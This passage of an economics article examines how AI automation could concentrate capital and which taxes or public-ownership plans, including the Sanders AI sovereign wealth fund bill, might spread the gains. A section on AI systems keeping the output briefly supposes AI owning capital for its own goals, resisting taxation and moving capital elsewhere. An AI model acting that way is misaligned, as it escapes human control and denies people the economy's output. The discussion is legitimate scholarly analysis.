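Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects those premises. They assume that people will still own the capital, that governments will still enforce property rights, and that machines far more capable than their owners will keep serving them. He points out that if AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would earn the highest returns. Their wealth would then outgrow every family's, just as a thrifty family's wealth outgrows that of families who save less. Property rights have also often collapsed in upheavals much smaller than this one would be.

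This objection is strong against predictions about who will own what in a century, but much weaker against predictions for the next few decades, when courts and share registers may still work much as they do now.

Mowshowitz also questions whether relative wealth matters. He would gladly accept a world in which other people owned whole galaxies if he had a thousand times as much as he has now and didn't age. The two families illustrate his point. The less thrifty family's spending rises from $80,000 in the first year to about $2.4 million a year by the end, and for almost 27 years it spends more than its richer neighbour. Patel, however, objects to the inequality itself.

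However, growth does nothing for people who start with no capital, because any multiple of zero is zero. Mowshowitz agrees that they would need transfers to survive once nobody would pay for their work, though a very small tax could fund those transfers in such a rich economy. He also accepts that great wealth can become political power, which might affect whether the tax is collected.

### How poor countries could lose their route to catching up

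Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorer countries had plenty of workers who could produce much more with imported equipment and know-how. The most successful, such as South Korea, began by exporting simple manufactured goods made with cheap labour and then moved on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could close this route to growth by making cheap labour less valuable.

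Their model applies the displacement and productivity effects of automation to whole countries. Suppose the world economy is like the ten-task example with as many machines as workers, where automating a fifth task cut wages by 15%. A country that owns no machines earns only wages, so it would lose 15% of its income. To break even, it would need to own about 82% as many machines per worker as the world average.

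A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers only when both live in the same country. A crowded country that pays for imported food with textiles could become unable to feed its people. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the adjustment to be easier in countries with shrinking workforces, such as China, because displaced workers can retire. Many African countries, by contrast, will need many new jobs.

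If machines could fully replace workers, wages might no longer make up for having less capital. Trammell and Patel expect that each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

Natural resources might help some countries. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a case in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers but still need scarce resources. In the long run, investors build machines until the machines earn only a normal return, which also fixes the wage. All the gains from better technology then go to the owners of the resources. Cheap energy already attracts data centres to the Gulf states.

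Income from natural resources is only about 5% of world income for now, so the poorest countries would get no more than that even if they owned all of the resources. Foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. AI could also reduce demand for some resources. If it cut oil's share of world spending from 4% to 3%, world output would have to grow by a third for exporters to earn as much as before. Exporters of the metals used in chips and robots could do much better than oil exporters.

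Korinek and Stiglitz also worried that private companies would keep the most advanced knowledge to themselves. Open-weight models have made this less of a problem than it seemed in 2021, because a firm in Nigeria can download much the same AI as a firm in Germany. Poor countries may even skip older technology, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread further there than in Germany. But running a downloaded model still takes chips and electricity, and a robot factory needs far more capital than a banking app.

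In the interview, Trammell prioritised buying shares in the companies that stand to gain, through either a state fund or subsidies for citizens' own savings. He would also keep investing in training, in case full automation takes a long time.

### Who would buy the output?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examines the argument that the economy would shrink if most people lost their wages, because companies would have no customers. Imas uses the example of an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where the workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' equipment. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income, so the island sells only 200 items a day even though its machines could produce 10,000.

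In a numerical version, output is whatever people choose to buy:

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − average fraction of income spent)

Suppose workers spend 90% of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20%. If workers receive 60% of income, the average is 62%, and basic spending (the part that doesn't depend on income) of 38 gives an output of 100, which is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62). If AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%, the average falls to 23.5%. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only to 40, so output drops to about 52.

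The weakness of this version is that the owners' savings vanish. In a real economy, owners would lend or invest them, and building a data centre creates demand just as buying dinner does. Imas therefore adds investment to the model. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half, and if interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that, output still collapses.

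He concludes that the economy probably won't shrink. For it to shrink, owners would have to want no more goods, including products that don't exist yet, and see no point in building more machines, while governments did nothing. Slower growth caused by weak demand is more plausible.

Demand is also unlikely to collapse while fortunes are growing very fast. Wealth grows by 18% a year only if new machines earn high returns, and those returns give owners a strong reason to keep buying machines. The economy could then grow quickly by producing rockets, data centres and robots for a few customers. People without capital could still afford very little, so rising output would not show that most people were doing well.

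Imas also describes a slower way for the economy to shrink, from *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In their model, people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's capital. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers, wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level as the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

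In Edhan and Hellman's model, by contrast, automation increases saving, and the evidence that rich people save more favours their version.

Bayraktar estimates how much of the gain from AI reaches shops. The richest tenth of households own 87.4% of shares, and the calculation assumes that they spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents:

0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 = about 1.6 cents

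An extra dollar of AI wealth therefore adds only about 1.6 cents to household spending. At a return of 8%, a dollar of share value represents about 8 cents of profit a year, so 1.6 cents is not as low as it sounds. If it is also a yearly figure, households spend about a fifth of the profit, the same fraction that Imas assumes for owners. If every household owned an equal number of shares and these spending rates stayed the same, the extra dollar would add 6.8 cents to spending.

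Bayraktar then asks whether AI's gains currently add more to demand than its losses take away. For each dollar of AI wealth, the baseline adds 0.5 cents for broad wage gains and subtracts 2.5 cents for the losses of workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. The net effect on demand is about −0.4 cents. But the two wage figures are assumptions, and raising the first from 0.5 to 0.9 cents would reverse the result. Even if AI wealth gains equalled 10% of GDP, the shortfall would be less than 0.04% of GDP.

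The paper's main model has no unsold goods, because prices adjust freely. In its pessimistic scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete and keeps workers from gaining skills, and total consumption is 51% lower than without automation. In the optimistic scenario, productivity grows faster and total consumption is 18% higher than without automation, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume about 17% less, because their wages fall and they own too little capital to make up the difference.

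## Which taxes could spread the gains?

If AI makes owners much richer than workers, a government could tax some of the gains and share the money among everyone. But the person who pays a tax isn't always the one who ends up poorer. For example, if investors respond to a tax on machines by building fewer of them, workers' wages may fall. Taxes on things that can't be moved and are in fixed supply, such as land, avoid this problem, but they can raise only a limited amount.

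| What the government taxes | Who bears the tax in the long run | What the tax discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Income from capital | Workers, if savers respond strongly; otherwise owners | Saving and investment |
| Robots and computing hardware | Customers, owners and the workers who use the machines | Automation, including the useful kind |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, whether from wages or from wealth | Work, and buying through taxed channels |
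| Rents, such as monopoly profits | Owners of the protected firms | Very little, if officials can identify the rents |
| Land and natural resources | Whoever owns them when the tax begins | Very little, apart from the search for new deposits |
| Inheritances | Heirs | Saving for heirs |

### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would reduce saving, and so permanently slow growth in an economy that grows by accumulating machines. They support it anyway because they see almost no other way to stop ownership, and the power that comes with it, from becoming extremely concentrated.

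Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as their labour still matters. If the tax pushes the return on machines below what savers require, they invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return after tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they earn less.

The earlier economy with an elasticity of substitution of two and a 40% weight on capital shows how large the effect could be. With 25% depreciation and a required return of 5%, each dollar of machines has to earn 30 cents a year. A 50% tax on the return after depreciation raises that to:

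required earnings = 25% + 5% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 35%

In the long run, the tax shrinks the stock of machines by 46% and cuts wages by 14%. The table sets wages without the tax at $100.

| Tax rate | Change in capital | Wages | Tax revenue | Wages plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | $100.0 | $0 | $100.0 |
| 25% | −20% | $94.3 | $5.1 | $99.4 |
| 50% | −46% | $86.0 | $10.3 | $96.3 |
| 75% | −77% | $72.4 | $13.3 | $85.7 |

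Workers lose even if the government gives them every dollar it collects. They lose more when machines can replace them more easily. If the elasticity were one, the 50% tax would cut wages by about 10% instead of 14%. Albrecht adds that a worldwide agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because it could stop owners from moving their machines to another country but not from spending their money instead of building new machines.

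The result depends on how savers respond. If they didn't respond at all, wages would stay at $100 and the 50% tax would give workers another $9.50. Albrecht uses a very strong response as a long-run benchmark, not as a measured fact. Any such response would shrink the stock of AI equipment faster than the stock of buildings. If firms stopped replacing machines that lose 25% of their value a year, the stock would shrink by 46% in just over two years. The same fall would take about 12 years for buildings that lose 5% a year.

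The tax also reduces inequality, even in Albrecht's case. At a rate of 50%, owners' income after tax falls from $19 to $10, a much larger proportional loss than workers suffer. Someone who cares mainly about the gap between owners and workers could therefore support the tax, even though it lowers workers' living standards.

Albrecht's argument fails once wages are negligible, because the tax has almost no wages left to reduce. Suppose machines do all the work and return 8% a year after depreciation, however many there are. Owners spend 5% of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 3%. Without a tax, people who own no capital receive nothing. A 25% tax on the return would give them 2% of the value of all capital each year but slow growth to 1%. A 10% tax would give them only 0.8%, but capital would grow by 2.2% a year, and after almost 80 years the lower tax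 would pay them more each year.

A government in that position must choose between more money now and more money later. It has this choice only because machines earn more than the minimum return savers accept. If the return had already fallen to that minimum, a tax would still shrink the stock of machines.

### Why automation could make capital harder to tax

People care much more about where they live than about where their investments are. A country that taxes capital heavily can therefore lose investment long before it loses many residents. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital at lower rates than wages, and they expect automation to widen the difference.

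Investors can avoid a tax by letting a factory wear out and building the next one in another country, without having to move the existing one. For example, an investor with the same amount of capital in two countries could respond to a tax increase in one by putting all new money into the other.

| Return after depreciation | Yearly depreciation | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much capital |
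|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8 years |
| 20% | None | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 25% | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 25% | 10 months |

High returns and rapid depreciation are both likely in an automated economy. Factories could also be built in more places. Today they need skilled workers nearby, but a factory full of robots could operate in an almost empty country, at sea or perhaps in space.

Large countries can pressure today's tax havens because most havens have small economies. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But if a country could grow simply by attracting machines, a successful haven might eventually have a larger economy than the countries trying to pressure it.

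AI capital is less mobile than this for now, because data centres need a lot of power and a grid connection, and both are scarce in late 2026. A country that has them can tax data centres somewhat more heavily before companies go elsewhere, but it would lose that ability if other countries built enough power stations.

### Why consumption taxes could replace taxes on wages

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how governments could raise money in two stages of automation. In the first stage, work becomes less important but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

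A shrinking labour share limits what a government can raise from wages, whatever rate it chooses:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

Here e measures how much people cut their hours when taxes rise. If e is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when the labour share is 10%. American governments collect taxes worth about 25% of GDP. If the labour share fell below about 29%, they could no longer collect that share of GDP from wages alone, though they might still collect more dollars than today if output had grown enough.

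Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue. With a 50% consumption tax, $150 buys $100 of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or existing wealth. The tax doesn't penalise saving. If the buyer invests the $150 for a year at 8%, it grows to $162 and buys $108 of goods, which is still 8% more. A 50% tax on returns would cut that gain to 4%. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every other tax in the United States.

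Even a flat consumption tax can redistribute a lot if everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. Suppose an economy has two people, and one of them owns all the machines, which do all the work and produce $100,000 of consumer goods a year. With a 100% tax, the owner consumes $75,000 of goods and the other person $25,000. With a 400% tax, they consume $60,000 and $40,000.

The tax can't discourage work in an economy where nobody works, but very high rates would cause other problems. At 400%, a $10 meal costs $50, so customers and restaurants have a strong reason to hide the sale. People also do more for themselves. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a tax leads someone to wash dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The harm from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it. Governments might then do better to tax some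 goods at higher rates than others, such as those that people use in time-consuming activities at home.

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) also favours taxing consumption. It uses a model of the American economy in which robots and AI become 50% more productive, and changes one tax at a time to find the rate best for the population as a whole.

| Tax | Best rate | Gain in welfare, as a percentage of consumption |
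|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 66.8% | 9.19% |
| Wages of unskilled workers | 14.3% | 0.27% |
| Income from capital | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| Robots and other automation | 0% | None |

The large gain from taxing consumption is weak evidence about automation, since the best rate was already about 63% before the machines improved. Most of the gain comes from paying the extra revenue to unskilled workers, who are more than half of the model's population. Output also falls by about a fifth. The ranking of the taxes is more useful than the rates, and it shows how much the results depend on who receives the revenue.

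In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) finds the shift to consumption taxes less radical than they do. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and the United States exempts so many kinds of saving that its income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households. He also doubts that making fine distinctions between goods would be worth the trouble.

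Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers, and he doubts that a basic income would be enough for them. He suggests using the revenue for large wage subsidies, so that people could earn a living from meaningful work with little market value. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as a structured day or a more stable society. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the money and deciding for themselves whether to work. The disagreement is largely about how big those benefits are, which neither paper measures.

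In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, is the efficient choice when machines do all the work. They object instead that it doesn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated. An owner who reinvests everything pays no tax until they spend the money, and in the meantime controls a growing share of the economy.

### Taxing rents before normal returns

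Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents before taxing the normal return on capital. For example, the delivery firm whose permit lets it earn 20% on its robots would keep running them if a government taxed away part of the 12 points above the normal return.

One option is a cash-flow tax, which lets a firm deduct the whole price of a machine immediately. Suppose the rate is 40% and a firm buys a $50,000 robot. The deduction saves it $20,000 in tax, so in effect the government has paid for 40% of the robot. If the firm sells the robot a year later, the government takes 40% of the robot's earnings and of the sale price.

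| Return on the robot | Earnings plus resale value | Government receives | Firm's return on its own $30,000 | Rent collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $54,000 | $21,600 | 8% | $0 |
| 20% | $60,000 | $24,000 | 20% | $2,400 |

In the top row, the government earns 8% on its $20,000, just as any other investor would, so it hasn't taxed the normal return. In the bottom row, it also collects 40% of the $6,000 rent. The firm has the same reason to buy the robot as it had without the tax.

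The cash-flow tax works well only if the government also shares in losses, and governments are reluctant to send cheques to failing firms. Officials may also wrongly treat a reward for risk as a rent. If nine out of ten chip start-ups fail, the tenth has to make a huge profit for investors to break even. A tax that takes most of that profit, without refunding anything to the other nine, would discourage people from starting any of them.

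Land is easier to tax because nobody has to create it. Suppose a site with a power connection earns $100,000 a year and investors require an 8% return, so it sells for $1.25 million. A 50% tax on the income cuts the price to $625,000. The current owner bears the whole loss, and the next buyer still earns 8%. The site doesn't move or shrink, and a data centre there pays the same rent as before. But officials must value the land separately from what people have added to it. If they count the power connection as land, fewer people will build connections.

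Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and data sets that nobody can reproduce. The supply of some of these is less fixed than it seems. A heavy tax on rare earths, for example, would give companies less reason to search for new deposits.

Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't take more than the resources earn. They earn about 5% of world income, so a 100% tax would raise at most $5 trillion a year, or about $600 per person. Taxing urban land would add to this, but it would raise less if automation led people and businesses to spread out.

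Resource taxes would raise much more if land or energy became the main limit on the number of machines. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to resource owners eventually, if robot factories and solar panels fill the world, but they think this could be a long way off.

### Taxes on robots, compute and tokens

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to replace the income tax that displaced workers would have paid. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy where automation raises total tax revenue. They still find a reason to tax robots, because automation lowers the wages of people in routine jobs relative to everyone else's.

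The government could help routine workers through the income tax alone, but the government sees only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it treats low earners very generously, skilled workers can qualify by working only a few hours a week. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to skilled workers' pay, so the government can support low earners with less risk that skilled workers will cut their hours to qualify.

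In a December 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired. Younger people can still choose other occupations, and a robot tax would weaken their reason to do so. This result depends on there being occupations that robots can't do, since young people would otherwise have no safer work to choose.

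Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use estimates of how robots have changed wages across the income distribution to work out which robot tax would best complement an income tax. This method avoids detailed assumptions about how robots and people work together. The April 2022 draft puts this tax at 3.8–6.4%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT report on the published version, gives 1–3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on inequality.

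Taxes this small would not stop most automation. A 3.7% tax on the $50,000 factory robot adds $1,850 to its price and about $600 a year to its user cost. That brings the user cost to $22,100 a year, still far less than the $45,000 cost of the worker it replaces. But the tax could stop "so-so" automation. The earlier robot that costs $44,000 a year would sell for about $118,000 on the same assumptions. The tax would add roughly $1,400 a year, making the robot more expensive than the worker, so the firm would keep the worker.

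These estimates come from an economy in which robots did a limited range of work, as Costinot and Werning relied on evidence about industrial robots in the United States from 1990 to 2007. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* considers more capable machines. The best robot tax in its model is zero when the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers is 1.9, and rises towards 10% when the elasticity is 20. Even then, a consumption tax does more good.

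A compute tax applies to AI chips or data centres. It makes every data centre more expensive, which discourages investment in the same way as a robot tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend it in the first stage only if the government can't raise enough by taxing consumption. A tax on a chip maker's monopoly profits doesn't make data centres more expensive, because it takes money the company would have earned anyway.

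A token tax applies to what AI models produce, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of text. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only when a household buys an AI service for its own use, because taxing businesses too can lead them to choose wasteful methods. Suppose a bakery can have its accounts done by AI for $95 or by a bookkeeper for $100. A 10% tax raises the price of AI to $104.50, so the bakery hires the bookkeeper. The work costs $5 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing. If some people think the job is worth the extra $5, a direct wage subsidy would be a more open way to pay for it.

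Value-added taxes avoid taxing business inputs by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases, so governments could extend them to AI services without inventing a new system. The tax should be a percentage of the price because AI prices are falling by about 70% a year. At that rate, a fixed charge per token that began at 10% of the price would exceed the price itself after two years.

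Robot and token taxes might also influence what inventors work on. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that taxing machines that replace people could encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. Such tools would help only while workers still had something valuable to add.

### Inheritance taxes

Trammell and Patel especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. People tend to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. A tax on inheritances therefore probably does less to discourage saving than a tax on living people's capital.

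But ordinary tax rates might not keep up with very fast-growing fortunes. In the earlier example of two families earning 20%, the thriftier one ended up 4.8 times as rich after 30 years. A 40% inheritance tax on that family alone would reduce the ratio to 2.9. The tax would have to take 79% of the larger fortune every generation to make the two equal again.

Inheritance taxes also depend on people dying and leaving their wealth to someone. If lives became much longer, or if more money went into trusts that never paid it out, the government could wait a very long time for its share. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for rich individuals, like the one American foundations have. If the government confiscated any shortfall, the rule would in effect be a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

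### When AI systems keep the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and use its output to pursue their own goals. Nobody earns wages, and human consumption is too small a part of the economy for a tax on it to capture much of the output. The government can then collect a large share of the output only by taxing capital itself, including its normal return.

They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. The more people take this year, the less is left to grow. In their basic model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital depends only on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later:

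tax rate = 1 − today's value of $1 of consumption next year

If people value next year's dollar at 96 cents, the best tax rate is 4%, regardless of how productive the AI is or what goals it has. This result assumes that faster growth gives people equally strong reasons to take more now and to wait. If people are less willing to wait for a richer future, the best rate is higher. In one example, it is about 11% when capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax.

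| Tax rate | Capital before tax | First payment | Capital left to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $120 | $4.80 | $115.20 |
| 11% | $120 | $13.20 | $106.80 |

After about 14 years, the lower tax would raise more each year than the higher one. Either rate is heavier than it sounds, because it applies to all of the capital, not just the year's income. In the top row, the government takes almost a quarter of the $20 the capital earned.

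Weinzierl questions whether such a tax would mean anything if people no longer controlled the AI, and asks why the systems would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address this question, since it assumes that the government can set the rate and collect the money. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI system might move its capital elsewhere.

If people do stay in control, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. Some lost investment would matter little in such a rich economy, and he argues that taxing the owners could make the system seem more legitimate. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, even though some theories advise against taxing normal returns.

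The harvesting model also fits a more ordinary case, in which a few people own the AI industry and already have almost everything they want to buy. They would reinvest nearly all their income and so owe little consumption tax, but courts and tax offices could still make them pay other taxes. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could build on corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities rather than people. But governments would have to change it, because deductions for depreciation and interest currently leave much of the normal return on capital untaxed.

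### Taxing capital or slowing automation

A government could also try to protect workers by slowing automation. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, compare this with taxing capital and sharing the revenue. The two University of Washington economists study an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is high enough, almost all income eventually goes to owners. They then ask which policy lets workers' consumption grow faster while keeping it at a chosen share of national income:

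growth with a capital tax = η × [r × (1 − share) − costs]

growth with slower automation = η × [r × (1 − share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) − costs]

Here r is the return on capital without either policy, and costs are depreciation plus the return that savers require. The number σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and η measures how easily people trade consumption for leisure. Both are below one. Suppose r is 20%, costs are 8%, σ and η are 0.5, and the government wants workers to consume 20% of national income.

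| Policy | What capital earns for its owners | Growth of workers' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | 16.0% | 4.0% a year |
| Slower automation | 12.8% | 2.4% a year |

After 50 years, workers' consumption would grow about sevenfold with the tax and about threefold with slower automation. Workers gain less from slower automation because firms can't use machines for tasks that machines could do well, so each machine earns less. The tax lets firms automate those tasks and then transfers part of the income.

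The comparison assumes that the government can collect the tax without losing capital to other countries, and that it pays the money to workers year after year. It also leaves out other reasons for slowing automation, such as giving people time to retrain. The tax also slows the accumulation of machines, which makes the labour share more likely to fall towards zero, so workers come to depend more on the payments.

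In a September 2024 draft, Bond and Kremens estimate that the United States is automating tasks too slowly for the labour share to disappear. AI has improved considerably since then, so automation may now be closer to the pace at which the labour share would disappear. But if it stays below that pace, most people will still live mainly on their wages, and Albrecht's objection to taxing capital will remain serious.

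## How could ownership of AI and robots be spread more widely?

A government can share the gains from AI by taxing the owners of machines every year, or it can turn more people into owners. The largest American proposal of 2026 would put half of every big AI company into a public fund. At the share prices of June 2026, the fund could pay each American about $1,000 a year. Together, the payments would equal about 3% of what American workers earn.

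Taxing owners and sharing ownership can give workers the same income. Suppose 20 workers earn $30,000 each while the owners of the machines receive $1.4 million. A 50% tax on the owners' income would give each worker another $35,000. Giving the workers half of the company that owns the machines would do the same if the company paid out all its profits. The results differ if the company keeps its profits and builds more machines. A tax on dividends then collects nothing, while the workers own half of a more valuable company. They can also vote on how to run it, but they lose money if it fails.

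The British economist James Meade made the classic case for wide ownership in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automation would leave a few immensely rich owners and a mass of badly paid workers, many of them servants. He argued that wages both steer people towards useful work and give them an income. If machines push down the market wage, a union or a minimum wage can hold it up, but some people then lose their jobs. High taxes and benefits support the poor but weaken the incentive to work and save. If everyone also had income from property, wages could fall far enough to keep people employed without making them poor.

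In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade suggested that the state should own about half of the nation's company shares, leave the managers alone and pay the dividends to citizens. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation". When Britain nationalised industries after the war, the state took control of them but gained little income, because it had to compensate the old owners.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, uses Meade's figure of one half but would not leave managers alone, as he wanted to. It would create a state-owned fund to hold investments for the public, and would tax companies that sell more than $200 million a year of AI computing hardware, data centre services, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. OpenAI takes in $200 million about every two days, so the tax would also apply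 to much smaller companies.

Companies would pay in new shares instead of cash. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the fund. The existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares but own only half the company. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to give the fund 60%. Companies that combine AI with other businesses, as Google and Amazon do, would have 90 days to separate them. That seems far too short for Google, which has built AI into its search engine.

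A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, including any special shares that give founders extra votes. This would give it exactly half of the votes, so it could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder to win one. It would appoint as many directors as its votes allow. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Sanders told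 reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

### Would it pay $1,000 each?

The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that this could provide more than $1,000 per person, and the arithmetic is right:

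$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 342 million people = about $1,020 a year

The payment would rise and fall with the value of AI companies. For scale, Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts American workers' earnings at almost $12 trillion a year.

| Value of the AI companies | Value of the fund | Payment per American | Total payments as a share of workers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
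| $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $510 | 1.5% |
| $14 trillion (June 2026) | $7 trillion | $1,020 | 3% |
| $42 trillion | $21 trillion | $3,070 | 9% |
| $120 trillion | $60 trillion | $8,770 | 25% |

For the fund to replace a quarter of today's wages, AI companies would have to become almost nine times as valuable. That could happen if AI takes over a quarter of paid work and its suppliers keep much of the gain. The fund would then pay out most when workers most needed the money. But if competition forced AI companies to pass the gains on to customers, they might be worth little even as wages fell.

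The $1,020 figure also depends on Congress spending the whole payout on cheques. The bill lets Congress use the money for health care, education and housing as well, and does not guarantee anyone a particular payment.

Finding the cash would be harder. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. For the fund's half to reach $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to all their shareholders. Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud together make only about $425 billion a year in operating profit at the current rate, before tax, and OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. Even if these companies stopped investing their profits in new data centres, they couldn't cover the full payment yet.

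The press release also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would lose none of its own money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but citizens would bear half of the fall through smaller payments.

### A tax on new investment too

Sanders describes the tax as a one-time levy. If investors believed that, the tax would do little to discourage new investment, because it would only take part of what companies had already built. But under the proposal's text, the tax would also apply to later share issues. A company would have to create one share for the fund for every new share it sold to investors or gave to its staff.

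Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion after paying the first tax, so the fund and the private shareholders each own $100 billion. It then sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund still owns half:

| | Before the data centre | After the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $100 billion | $110 billion |
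| Original private shareholders | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| New investors | $0 | $20 billion |

The original shareholders lose $10 billion on a sound investment. They break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion, twice its cost. A company could avoid this by borrowing, since the bill doesn't tax debt. It could also use its own profits, and the fund would then bear half the cost by giving up dividends. Both options favour Nvidia and other profitable companies over young firms that depend on selling shares.

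The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem. If a robot maker worth $3 billion has sales of $199 million, its owners would lose $1.5 billion by selling slightly more. Founders would expect to lose half of their company if it succeeded.

Norway shows that a state can take more than half of an industry's profits without stopping investment. Its 78% tax on oil profits works like the cash-flow tax in the robot example, so the state also pays most of the cost of a new oil well. The Sanders bill takes half the reward from new shares without paying half the cost. It could be much less harmful if the fund paid for its share of later investments.

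Slower investment isn't purely a drawback to Sanders, though. His press release says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

### Other plans for a public stake

OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed a much smaller public stake. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, though the company calls the paper's ideas "early and exploratory". The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy.

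In June, Fortune (2026) described a voluntary version in which AI companies would donate shares, which industry estimates put at 1% to 5%. The following month, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed giving 5%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake is worth about $62 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $9 a year.

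Altman wants other companies to match the offer. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth a combined $800 billion or so, enough for about $117 per American each year. Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making profits. Giving away 5% would be a good deal for them if it persuaded the government to protect the other 95%.

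Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that President Trump said in June that with a public stake "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller explanation on a podcast. Vance argued that industrialisation had destabilised Europe by making the rich much richer, not by causing mass joblessness. He rejected yearly cash payments because he thinks they make the poor subservient to the rich. He prefers "pre-distribution", which he described as giving ordinary people a seat at the bargaining table.

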